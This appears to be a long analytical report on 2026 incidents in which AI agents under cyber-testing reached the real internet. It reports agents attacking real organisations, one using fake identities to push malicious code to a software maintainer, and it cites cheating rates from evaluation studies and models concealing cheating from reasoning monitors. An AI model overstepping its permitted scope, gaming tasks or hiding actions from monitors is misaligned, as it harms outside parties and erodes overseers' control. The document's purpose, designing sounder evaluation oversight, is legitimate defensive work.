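Sampling works much better if the reviewer looks for an open connection instead of an attack. In July's count, only about one run in 23,500 led to a known break-in, but the connection was presumably open in every run that used a faulty environment. If there were 1,000 such runs (an invented number), a 1% sample of all runs would include about ten of them on average, with less than a one in 20,000 chance of including none. The reviewer would need network records or configuration settings, because a model may never mention a connection it doesn't use. Testing the connection before the first run would be better still, since a later review can only find harm that has already happened.

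### AISI left the connection open on purpose

AISI deliberately left internet access on in its late July tests, partly so that its agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a maintainer of real open-source software to accept malicious code.

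The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on someone outside the test being careful.

AISI's published summary does not name the person or body that approved the access. There may have been no specific approval, because open access was standard in the institute's cyber tests and people setting up a new test may not need permission to use a default setting, even a dangerous one. Anthropic's mistake was that nobody checked the connection, whereas people at AISI knew about the connection but apparently did not have to justify it again for a more capable model.

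AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard there. AISI is also adding fine-grained network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It already used such network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, which needed them most. The requirement to justify access will help most if somebody outside the test team judges the justification, because a team that wants internet access can usually think of a reason for it.

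Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, but AISI's continued, and two days later agents running Mythos 5 began acting against real people. Anthropic did not yet know everything that had happened, and a government tester need not stop whenever a company does. But a developer that finds its models attacking real systems should at least warn everyone else who is testing them without safeguards.

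### One fault, several customers

On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. The sandbox again had an unintended internet connection, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said that the fictional target also shared its name with a real domain. A day later Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Irregular told Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

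When several developers use the same contractor, one mistake can defeat every developer's precautions. This common-cause failure is hard for any single developer to notice because each sees only its own runs. Only the contractor knows who else used the faulty environment. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients had been affected, but the firm declined to say. A week later, it wrote that the incident had involved "a few of our customers" and that it had waited for them to make their own statements.

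Irregular had a reasonable motive for waiting to publish, since its customers' tests are confidential, but it had less reason to delay warning those customers. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and CyberScoop dates OpenAI's incident to 29 July, which may be when OpenAI heard about it. If the run itself took place on 29 July, the environment was still in use two days after Anthropic's warning. Irregular writes that it acted promptly and fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, which is compatible with either reading.

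Contracts could deal with this in advance. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that they usually cover one engagement, although the customer also depends on infrastructure that the tester uses for other work. It suggests that every evaluation leave a record of the version, the configuration and the person who approved it, so that a customer can find out months later whether its runs used a faulty set-up. Such records could have helped Anthropic in July, when it had to work out for itself which runs had been connected.

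### Who should do what

The cases support the fairly specific division of responsibility proposed in the table. No developer or tester is known to follow all of it.

| Task | When a contractor runs the test | When a government body runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the network boundary | The developer writes it down and the contractor confirms it | The government body writes it down and the developer agrees before lifting safeguards |
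| Verify the boundary | The developer, or another firm, tests the live network | A separate public body tests the live network |
| Watch the run live | The contractor, with serious alerts also going to the developer | The government body |
| Stop the run | Either party, without the other's consent | Either party, without the other's consent |
| Notify victims | Whoever discovers the harm; the contractor also warns its other customers | The government body, which also warns the developer |

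Verification is the task most likely to cause an argument. Contractors may object that a developer who inspects their sandbox could learn about the tasks and interfere with an independent test. That is a good reason to keep the developer away from the answers and scoring. But somebody can still test whether the internet is reachable from inside the sandbox, because doing so reveals almost nothing about the tasks.

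The objection is stronger for a government tester. A company should not control the body that assesses its models, and a government may not want the company's engineers on its network. Another public body could do the work instead. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, later helped to review the security architecture of AISI's Zero Energy test.

The organisation that runs the test should do the live monitoring, because it knows what each task permits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that, following the AISI incident, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. The developer should also receive the serious alerts, because it may be the only party that can tell whether the same model is behaving strangely elsewhere.

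Either party should be able to stop a run alone, since a disagreement about who has the authority could last until stopping no longer helps. A developer might abuse this power to cut short an unflattering government test, so the tester should be free to report publicly that the developer stopped it. After the two August disclosures, OpenAI said it would review its outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and conditions for stopping a run. Developers evidently do not regard these as matters for the tester alone.

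Victims need to hear about an incident quickly, even if the full story is unclear. Anthropic had identified its three July incidents by Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. They could have spent that weekend changing stolen passwords and checking for damage. Irregular says it also made sure the affected parties heard. That is a sensible backup, but a contract should name one party that must notify victims, because if both firms are responsible, each may again assume that the other has done it.

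### Are Anthropic's new conditions a separation of duties?

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model, and the organisation should verify this before every evaluation. It should also check that each task has a solution, state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and monitor every run live. If a model goes beyond those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

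Anthropic now wants partners to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction is still clear, but the statement is false and may mislead the model about where it is. This change takes little effort, but it depends on the model obeying.

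Under Anthropic's list, the partner that builds the sandbox also verifies it, monitors the run and ends it. For most tests, the commitment is still only a promise, because the list does not require Anthropic's staff to see the result of a network test before an ordinary evaluation begins.

Tests that need internet access come closer to a real separation of duties. For these, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope. At least two organisations then have to consider the risk, although Anthropic does not say outright it will refuse to provide the model if the answer is no.

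A written promise is still useful, because an engineer at a contractor can no longer assume that checking the network is Anthropic's job. By September, Anthropic was also calling the practices requirements that partners "must meet", and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* had already described them as compulsory. A contractor that ignored them could presumably lose access to the models, which is a serious threat to a firm whose business is testing them.

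But a promise works best against carelessness or bad faith, and the failures with Irregular were apparently honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer misreads a setting and sincerely confirms that the sandbox is sealed. The contractor believes it has kept its commitment and Anthropic has a signed assurance, but the model has internet access again. Live monitoring might catch the error, but the contractor also runs the monitoring and may have configured it on the same mistaken assumption.

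Anthropic could turn the promise into a separation of duties without much effort, because the contractor's sandbox has to connect to a model that Anthropic controls. It could withhold that connection until somebody who did not build the sandbox has tried to reach the internet from it and failed. It could also ask for the test to be repeated whenever the contractor changes the network. In July the company promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, which might eventually include a check like this.

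Contractors would probably complain about the delay because they have so little time, but an hour-long test would add about 2% to a job with a 48-hour deadline.

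## How should duties be divided so that one person's mistake is caught?

An evaluation team needs at least three people to give every risky change a real second check: one to build and start the test, one to approve it, and one to look after the monitoring. The person checking also has to be unlikely to repeat the first person's mistake. Two people who trust the same diagram catch few more mistakes than one would. Anthropic and Irregular both had experts involved, but neither firm caught a misunderstanding about internet access.

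### Where the rule comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure computers. One of these, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. No single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open the lock. Accidents are the most relevant of the three here, since nobody involved in the 2026 incidents appears to have been dishonest.

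Clark and Wilson brought a similar idea to business software in 1987. They argued that companies worry more about whether their records are correct than about who can read them, which is the main concern of armed forces. A purchase, for example, has four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and approving the payment. An employee who controlled all four could pay an invented company for goods that never arrived. If a different person handles each step, several people would have to conspire to commit that fraud, and an honest mistake will probably show up as a mismatch between the records. Clark and Wilson also wanted the person who certifies a procedure as sound to be different from the person who runs it.

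NIST, the US standards agency, has since made the principle part of routine administration through its catalogue of protective measures, or controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under control AC-5, an organisation writes down which duties need different people, then sets the access rights on its computers to match. A policy against engineers approving their own changes is therefore not enough if the software still lets them. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, because those records would show misuse of that access.

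Two further controls cover changes to a system's configuration. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which kinds of change need approval, considers how each change affects security, and records the decision. CM-5 limits who can make changes, so that an engineer can't skip the review. A stricter option, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, allows a change only if two qualified people approve and implement it, and makes both accountable.

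These controls are still current, since NIST listed no changes to them in its August 2025 update. But each organisation has to specify the details itself, so an AI developer could apply AC-5 carefully to its customer database and forget its test sandboxes.

Software teams use the same idea when they change code. SLSA is a standard for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users. At the highest level of its *Source* track, two trusted people must agree to every change in the protected parts of a codebase. These can be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers if the organisation does not trust the author to approve changes.

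Some of SLSA's rules would help evaluation teams. An approval covers only the final version, so an engineer who adjusts the network after sign-off needs a new sign-off. An approval also applies to only one context, so permission for one sandbox would not extend to a copy on another network. Teams could sensibly treat a more capable model as a new context too, because AISI ran into problems when it carried over a judgement about internet access from weaker models.

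Engineers often write sandbox settings as code, in which case a team can use the SLSA rule as it stands. But if someone changes a setting by hand on a live machine, there is no proposed change to review, so the team has to block such changes or at least detect them.

Separation of duties has traditionally been aimed mostly at dishonest insiders. NIST's explanation of AC-5, its separation-of-duties control, is about abuse of access and malevolent activity, for instance. The second person mainly has to be honest to stop a thief, but to catch a mistake they also have to know what it would look like and have their own way of finding it.

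### Who may do what in an evaluation

The two tables below apply the principle to the jobs in a dangerous-capability evaluation. They are a proposal, since neither NIST nor SLSA sets out roles for such tests.

| Duty | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Write the task | Test designer |
| Change the network rules | Infrastructure engineer |
| Issue credentials to the model | Infrastructure engineer |
| Approve the run | Safety reviewer |
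| Start the run | Operator |
| Read the logs | Everyone involved |
| Change the monitor | On-call security team |

| One person should never both | Reason |
|---|---|
| Write the task and approve the run | The designer wants the result and already believes that the task works |
| Change the network rules and approve the run | An engineer who misread a setting while building will probably misread it again while checking |
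| Issue credentials and approve the run | Nobody else would ask whether the model needs that much access |
| Start the run and approve it | An operator with a deadline could treat the approval as a formality |
| Change the monitor and approve the run | One wrong idea of what the task permits would affect both the approval and the alarms |
| Change the network rules and change the monitor | Someone who wrongly believes a path is closed could leave it open and unwatched |
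| Issue credentials and change the monitor | The same person could grant access and, even by accident, hide its use |
| Start the run and change the monitor | An operator could silence an inconvenient alarm to let the run finish |

Five of the eight pairs include approving the run, and four include changing the monitor. The safety reviewer should therefore do nothing else that shapes the run, and the person who changes the monitor should not handle the network or credentials, or start the run. The designer still has to tell the security team what each task permits, but the security team changes the monitor.

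Other combinations of duties are usually safe. A designer may start an approved run, and one engineer may handle both the network and the credentials, because the reviewer will check both. Anyone may read the logs, as long as nobody involved in the run can edit or delete them.

The tables omit stopping a run because nobody should need a second person's agreement to do it. A similar exception makes sense for emergency repairs. An engineer working alone at night should be able to close a network path immediately, but should have to wait for a reviewer before opening one.

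### What can a small team do?

The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning as examples of functions to assign to different people. A team of four is too small to divide work that finely, but it can avoid all eight forbidden pairs if one person writes the task, sets up the network, issues the credentials and starts the run, another approves it, and a third controls the monitor. A team of two could borrow a reviewer from elsewhere in the organisation, or hand control of the monitor to the company's security staff.

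The three people can switch jobs. Nash and Poland describe a policy they found in commercial use, "dynamic" separation of duty, which lets people hold several roles as long as they don't hold conflicting roles for the same piece of work. An engineer could build one sandbox on Monday and review a colleague's on Tuesday. NIST suggests rotating two-person duties to make collusion harder. For an evaluation team, the greater benefit is probably that every reviewer has recently built a sandbox and knows where mistakes tend to be.

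Rotation works less well in a very small group. If Ana reviews Ben's work on Monday and Ben reviews hers on Tuesday, each has a reason to be lenient. A team of three or more can avoid direct swaps, and an occasional outside reviewer would help further.

Another option is to require a second approver only for changes to the network, credentials or monitor. Suppose a team makes 40 changes a week, three of them in these areas, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing everything would take more than 13 hours a week, while reviewing the three would take one. SLSA similarly lets an organisation choose which parts of its code to protect. The risk is that somebody mislabels a change, since a routine software update might open a network connection. The requirement should therefore depend on which files and machines the change touches, rather than on how the engineer describes it.

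Ordinary security practice also reserves separation of duties for higher-impact systems. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* marks AC-5, the separation-of-duties control, for the moderate and high levels of protection, and Tarleton State University's *AC-5* requires it only for high-impact resources. An evaluation team could easily rate its sandbox too low, because organisations tend to rate a system by the value of the data and services inside it, and a sandbox full of fictional companies contains almost nothing of value. The danger comes from what the model might do outside the sandbox, so a hacking test with the safeguards off should get the highest rating.

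### Why are two checkers worth less than they seem?

Suppose that one sandbox in 100 has an unintended open network path, and that each checker misses 20% of such faults (both numbers are invented). Among 10,000 sandboxes, 100 are faulty, and a single checker misses 20 of them. If a second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second checker misses 20% of those 20, so four get through.

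Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both of them, such as an out-of-date network diagram. Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the share of failures with a common cause, so beta here is 0.5. If Q is the chance that one checker misses a fault, the chance that both miss it is roughly:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The shared misses contribute 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the independent ones contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is 0.11, so about 11 of the 100 faulty sandboxes get through, nearly three times as many as with independent checkers.

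| Faulty sandboxes let through, out of 100 | Independent misses | 10% of misses shared | 50% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two checkers | 4 | about 5 | about 11 |
| Three checkers | fewer than 1 | about 3 | about 10 |

In the last column, a third checker catches only about one more fault. A team with this problem could hire ten more reviewers and still let through ten faulty sandboxes, because every reviewer would be using the same bad diagram. Correcting the diagram would help much more than adding reviewers.

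The best-known evidence that people share mistakes in this way comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This makes a system more reliable only if the versions rarely fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions, which programmers at two universities wrote independently from the same specification.

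Each version then went through one million automated tests. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both should fail on the same input only about once in a million. In the experiment, many versions failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, a conclusion quoted by Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software. A later analysis, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), adds that the versions were extremely reliable individually, so even good programmers had made mistakes that coincided.

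Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. They had limited their original conclusion to the particular problem they set. But two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, also argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently when software has to be extremely reliable.

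The experiment was on programs, so an evaluation team cannot use it to estimate its own beta. But it does show that people who work separately may still fail in the same places. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for everybody, which should be as true of network settings as of code.

### Giving the checkers different evidence

Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the shared failures. By analogy, moving a safety reviewer to another department will not help much if they still read the engineer's diagram. NIST sets a stricter standard for filters that inspect data passing between secure systems. It counts two filters as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries, as with image filters from two vendors.

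Two people are more likely to catch a mistake if they check different evidence. One can compare the settings with the designer's written limits, while the other ignores the documents and tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. If the first check misses 20% of open paths and the live test misses 5% for unrelated reasons, one open path in 100 gets past both. Two careful people reading the same settings would miss many more, and might take longer.

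An impartial reviewer can still miss a mistake. NIST expects independent penetration testers, who look for security weaknesses by attacking a system, to have no conflict of interest over the system they test. A reviewer from another company might meet that standard and still rely, like everyone else, on the prompt's statement that the sandbox is offline.

A single fault can defeat the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident concludes that these controls must be independent of one another. For example, if a monitor gets its list of network connections from the service that is supposed to restrict them, a fault in that service could allow a forbidden connection and also hide it from the monitor.

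A team can estimate how often its checkers fail together by planting faults. It could put 50 deliberately misconfigured sandboxes, disconnected from any real network, among those awaiting review. Suppose two checkers each miss ten of them. If their mistakes were independent, about two sandboxes would get past both. If six do, the formula gives a beta of about 0.56, and the team should find out what the six had in common. The exact figure would be unreliable with a sample of only 50, but the list of shared misses would still be useful.

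### When does separation make things worse?

The events at OpenAI from May to July are a fair argument against dividing the work any further. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what their colleagues had found in May and June. The work was already divided among plenty of people, but it seems no one was responsible for putting their knowledge together.

Each evaluation should have one named owner who is responsible for the whole evaluation but can't approve the run. This would probably be the test designer or the manager who needs the result. The owner keeps the history of warnings and changes, tracks who has checked what, gives all of this to the reviewer, and answers for any gap between the checks.

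Checkers may also be less careful when they know that someone else will look. In the example above, one careful checker lets through 20 faulty sandboxes. If having a colleague makes each checker miss 45%, two independent checkers also let through about 20. If half of their misses have a common cause, a miss rate of about 34% each is enough to cancel the benefit of the second checker. Giving each checker a different question and recording their answers separately makes it harder for them to rely on each other.

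A second checker also adds false objections. Suppose each checker wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 sound sandboxes. One checker holds up 495 of them, and two independent checkers hold up about 965. If each unnecessary hold-up wastes an hour, the second checker wastes about 470 hours and catches nine to 16 more open sandboxes, or roughly 30 to 50 hours for each one caught. That is easily justified for a hacking test with the safeguards off, where one open path can lead to a break-in at a real company, but it would be absurd for a written chemistry quiz that gives the model no tools.

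The most difficult objection is that the reviewer may not know enough to judge. If engineers have spent months on a complicated sandbox, a reviewer who arrives on the last day will probably believe what they say about it. The second signature then makes everyone more confident without making the test safer. NIST's two-person control requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. In a new field, few people have that skill, and most of them work on building sandboxes.

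### Designing together, approving separately

It would be a mistake to keep the people who write tasks apart from the people who build networks for the sake of independence, because they need to work together. A designer and an engineer could have found the false statement in Anthropic's prompts in one conversation. Reviewers also learn more if they see the design early.

Someone other than the person who proposes a change should approve it. In an example from the space industry, given in SPARTA's *CM-3(4)*, an engineer proposes a change to a spacecraft's flight software, and an official, often from mission assurance, must sign off on its security effects before anyone packages it for upload. Open Security Architecture says that, for new systems, organisations should consider including the developers' representatives on the board that approves changes. An evaluation team could let the designer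 and engineer attend the review and explain their choices, but leave the decision to the safety reviewer.

A reviewer who attends every design meeting will gradually absorb the team's assumptions. One way to limit this is to involve the reviewer only twice. Early on, while the plan is still easy to change, they read it and ask what would happen if the model left its intended route. Once the sandbox is ready, they test it against the written limits before hearing the engineers' explanation, because afterwards they are likely to look for what they have been told is there.

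### Can an AI model be the second reviewer?

Qualified people are scarce, so developers have a reason to use AI models as reviewers instead. Anthropic already runs an automated review of infrastructure code changes before they merge into the main codebase. It did not say in its August post whether this review can block a change or how often it catches something important. A reviewer, human or AI, can only help with the changes it sees, and the July incidents happened in an outside firm's environment.

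Under SLSA's rules, a model could not be either of the two approvers, because a trusted person must be human. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software components automatically, but only for stated purposes and if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A model that reviews code would often fail this test, because an engineer who can edit its instructions could, deliberately or not, cause it to miss problems in their own change.

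Text inside the code might also influence the reviewing model. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training to remove the habit. Nobody has reported that the habit affected a real infrastructure review, but if one model writes a network change and another reviews it, the reviewing model should probably see the code without the comments.

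Models are also easy to copy, so a large panel of them is easy to assemble. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, and that people have started to experiment with this. But copies of a model have the same training and will tend to share the same blind spots. If 90% of their misses have a common cause, a second copy reduces the faulty sandboxes in the example from 20 to about 18. A model from another developer might do better, though the 1986 experiment is a reason to measure the overlap before relying on that model.

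The best evidence for automated reviewers comes from Anthropic's training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic has not published how many faults the software missed, so outsiders cannot fairly compare it with human reviewers.

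Anthropic now also asks its outside testers to have the model under test look for flaws in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision. A person can confirm any flaw the model reports, but a report of no flaws is much weaker evidence, because the model may have missed one or, in the worst case, kept quiet about it.

For now, a team should let an AI reviewer block a change but not approve one, because a mistaken block only delays the work, while a mistaken approval may open a path to the internet. Someone other than the person who made the change should be able to overrule a block, but they should have to write down why the warning was wrong. The human reviewer should also record a decision before seeing the model's. Otherwise they may simply agree with the model, leaving the team with only one independent review.

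## What should be checked before a run starts, and by whom?

Two independent reviewers can still approve a dangerous run if neither knows what evidence to ask for. Before a hacking test starts, someone should have solved the task within its own rules, tried and failed to reach the internet from the finished sandbox, and seen the monitor stop a practice run. Software can run most of these checks and should repeat them before every evaluation. People still have to decide whether the limits make sense and whether an old approval still applies to a more capable model.

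### Eight gates for one hacking test

The table lists a proposed sequence of checks for a hacking test with the safeguards off and no internet access. The sequence combines the practices that Anthropic published in August 2026 with lessons from the year's incidents. In a small team, one person may appear in several rows, as long as nobody accepts their own evidence.

| Gate | Evidence | Who supplies it | Who accepts it | Failure it would catch |
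|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | A worked solution that stays within the written limits | Test designer | Someone who did not write the task | An impossible task |
| Environment build | The settings and a list of every credential | Infrastructure engineer | A second engineer or the safety reviewer | A login that many runs share |
| Network boundary | Failed attempts to reach the internet from the finished sandbox | Security team, using a probe the engineer cannot edit | Safety reviewer | A connection left open by mistake |
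| Live monitoring | A practice violation that ended the run and alerted a person | On-call security team | Safety reviewer | A monitor that is off or alerts nobody |
| Approval | All of the above, with a reason for each missing safeguard | The evaluation's owner | Safety reviewer | A gap between the checks |
| Small trial | Full transcripts and network logs | Operator | Test designer and safety reviewer | Broken tools or a misleading prompt |
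| Full run | Proof that the live settings match the approved ones | Operator | Safety reviewer | A run that differs from the approved one |
| Re-approval | A list of changes, with new results from the affected gates | Whoever made the change | Safety reviewer | A risky change after approval |

The reviewer gives approval before any trial run because even one run can do harm. The reviewer first approves a fixed number of trial runs, then decides whether to approve the rest after seeing the results. The owner may present the evidence as a safety case. The review gate is useful only if the reviewer can refuse approval.

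### Can anyone solve the task within its rules?

Anthropic asks outside testers for a solvability check because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The task's designer should supply a solution, and someone else should run it in the finished sandbox, since a task that is solvable as designed becomes impossible if a server fails to start.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates how often models cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or left the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. It gave five models hacking exercises and did not prompt any of them to cheat. An automated monitor then checked each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on examples of cheating they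 had found by hand, to estimate how often it missed cheating.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

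AISI did not compare solvable tasks with impossible ones, so its rates cannot show how much a solvability check would help. But its most serious case involved a task that was impossible because of an accidental misconfiguration. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. AISI found no damage, but thought the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. Later that month, faulty prompts in another AISI test again led agents to believe there was no permitted solution, so AISI evidently knew about the danger before it had a reliable check for it.

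After its own incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises, including one that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. In Anthropic's replication of the hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems, but even the lower rate is far too high for a test that depends on the model's restraint.

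An evaluation may still need tasks that no model has solved, like many of those in OpenAI's ExploitGym. The designer knows the intended solution, so a script can carry it out to prove that it works. The model might still fail, so it also needs a way to stop. In the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The solvability check should therefore also test that the command for giving up ends the run.

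The wording of the goal can also affect how often agents cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating, changed a prompt that asked agents to beat the best chess programs. The new prompt asked them to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. A designer should therefore set a goal that an honest attempt can achieve.

### How can a team show that a sandbox is sealed?

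Anthropic asks testers to seal the sandbox by default and check it before every evaluation. It also wants them to keep the access keys for the model connection outside the sandbox, presumably so that the model cannot find and misuse them.

The check is worth repeating because somebody may have opened the sandbox to the internet to install software since the last check and forgotten to close the connection. Documents cannot replace a live test, since all four of Anthropic's incidents involved a prompt containing the false statement that there was no internet access.

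Irregular, the contractor in those incidents, points out that people constantly register new web addresses, so a fictional company's name may become real after the designer has chosen it. The firm now says somebody should recheck evaluations before each run. Software could do the name search in seconds.

Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape from the sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. They should run the attempt without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only to another closed environment.

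Anthropic recommends extensive practice at escaping the sandbox because an evaluation may include thousands of runs. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a way out. Twenty practice attempts have about a 2% chance of finding it, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99% chance. A team would need about 3,000 practice attempts for a 95% chance of finding the weakness before the evaluation. Practice should work somewhat better than these figures suggest, because a model that is looking for an escape will probably find one more often than a model with another task. But a few failed attempts are still only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

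### Who needs to know the limits?

The model, the monitor and the on-call responder all need the same written limits on which systems the model may attack, which actions it may take and which networks it must leave alone. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the case in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead with the attack much less often. This result supports Anthropic's advice to write limits as instructions.

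*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company dreadnode, provides better figures. The study tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, with internet tools available each time. Without a rule against cheating, models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs. This fell to 18.6% when models were told to solve the task legitimately and given a short list of things not to do, and to 8.5% with a longer list and a threat of automatic failure. Honest solutions rose from 132 with no rule to 174 with the strictest rules, so the rules did not seem to make the test less useful.

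A better prompt takes almost no effort to write, so every evaluation should have one, but it doesn't justify weakening any other gate. Even with the strictest prompt, models tried to cheat in about 43 of 506 runs. The attempts also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is more worrying for containment. In *CheatBench*, reminders to work honestly often helped, but one model cheated more after being reminded to do its own work.

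The monitor has to catch what the prompt doesn't prevent. Anthropic wants it to check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity against the exercise's limits. The company's own monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect and ends the task.

AISI's study shows that reading the model's reasoning is not enough. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40%. Asking models afterwards is also unreliable. AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

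Before a run passes the monitoring gate, the security team should stage a harmless violation, such as having a scripted agent contact a dummy server outside the limits. The run should end, and the person on duty should get the alert. A drill like this might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before the September escape. Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Someone will eventually want to turn the monitor off for a routine test to save money, so the system should not let a run start without it.

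### What can a small trial find?

A small trial is good at finding common faults if somebody reads the transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations. It also cites a case in which AISI had underestimated models' hacking ability because some of them refused to continue. The score would show either problem only as a failure.

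A trial can also show whether two organisations are running the same test. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), UK, EU and Australian bodies first ran ordinary versions of two hacking benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, to check that their set-ups matched. A developer and its contractor could run a similar check and compare their assumptions about the network at the same time.

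A small trial will probably miss rare behaviour. At the cheating rates AISI measured, a trial of 20 runs would have an 80% to 95% chance of including at least one attempt. But Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a 20-run trial would have less than a 0.2% chance of including one.

A clean trial, even one of 100 runs, is not a good reason to relax the monitoring. If the true rate of some harmful behaviour were 3%, a team would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. At that rate, an evaluation of 5,000 runs would contain about 150 cases.

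Trial runs should also be as long as the real ones, because Irregular's incidents usually came late in a simulation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer would learn very little about runs like these from a one-hour trial.

The full run should use exactly the settings that the reviewer approved. Software can compare the run's settings with the approved ones and block the run if they differ. After a change, the team should repeat only the gates it affects. A new prompt needs another solvability check, for example, while a more capable model has to go through every gate again, because each earlier judgement depended on what the model could do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly reviewed its paused workloads one by one, and a significant number of those involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August.

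### Are approval boards any use?

Many software engineers would expect eight gates to add delay without adding much safety. Some evidence from DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, supports this view. DORA measures how long a change takes to reach users, how often an organisation releases changes, what share of changes fail, and how long it takes to restore service after a failure.

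Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported DORA's early survey results in their book *Accelerate* (2018). Organisations that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed just as often. The book concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

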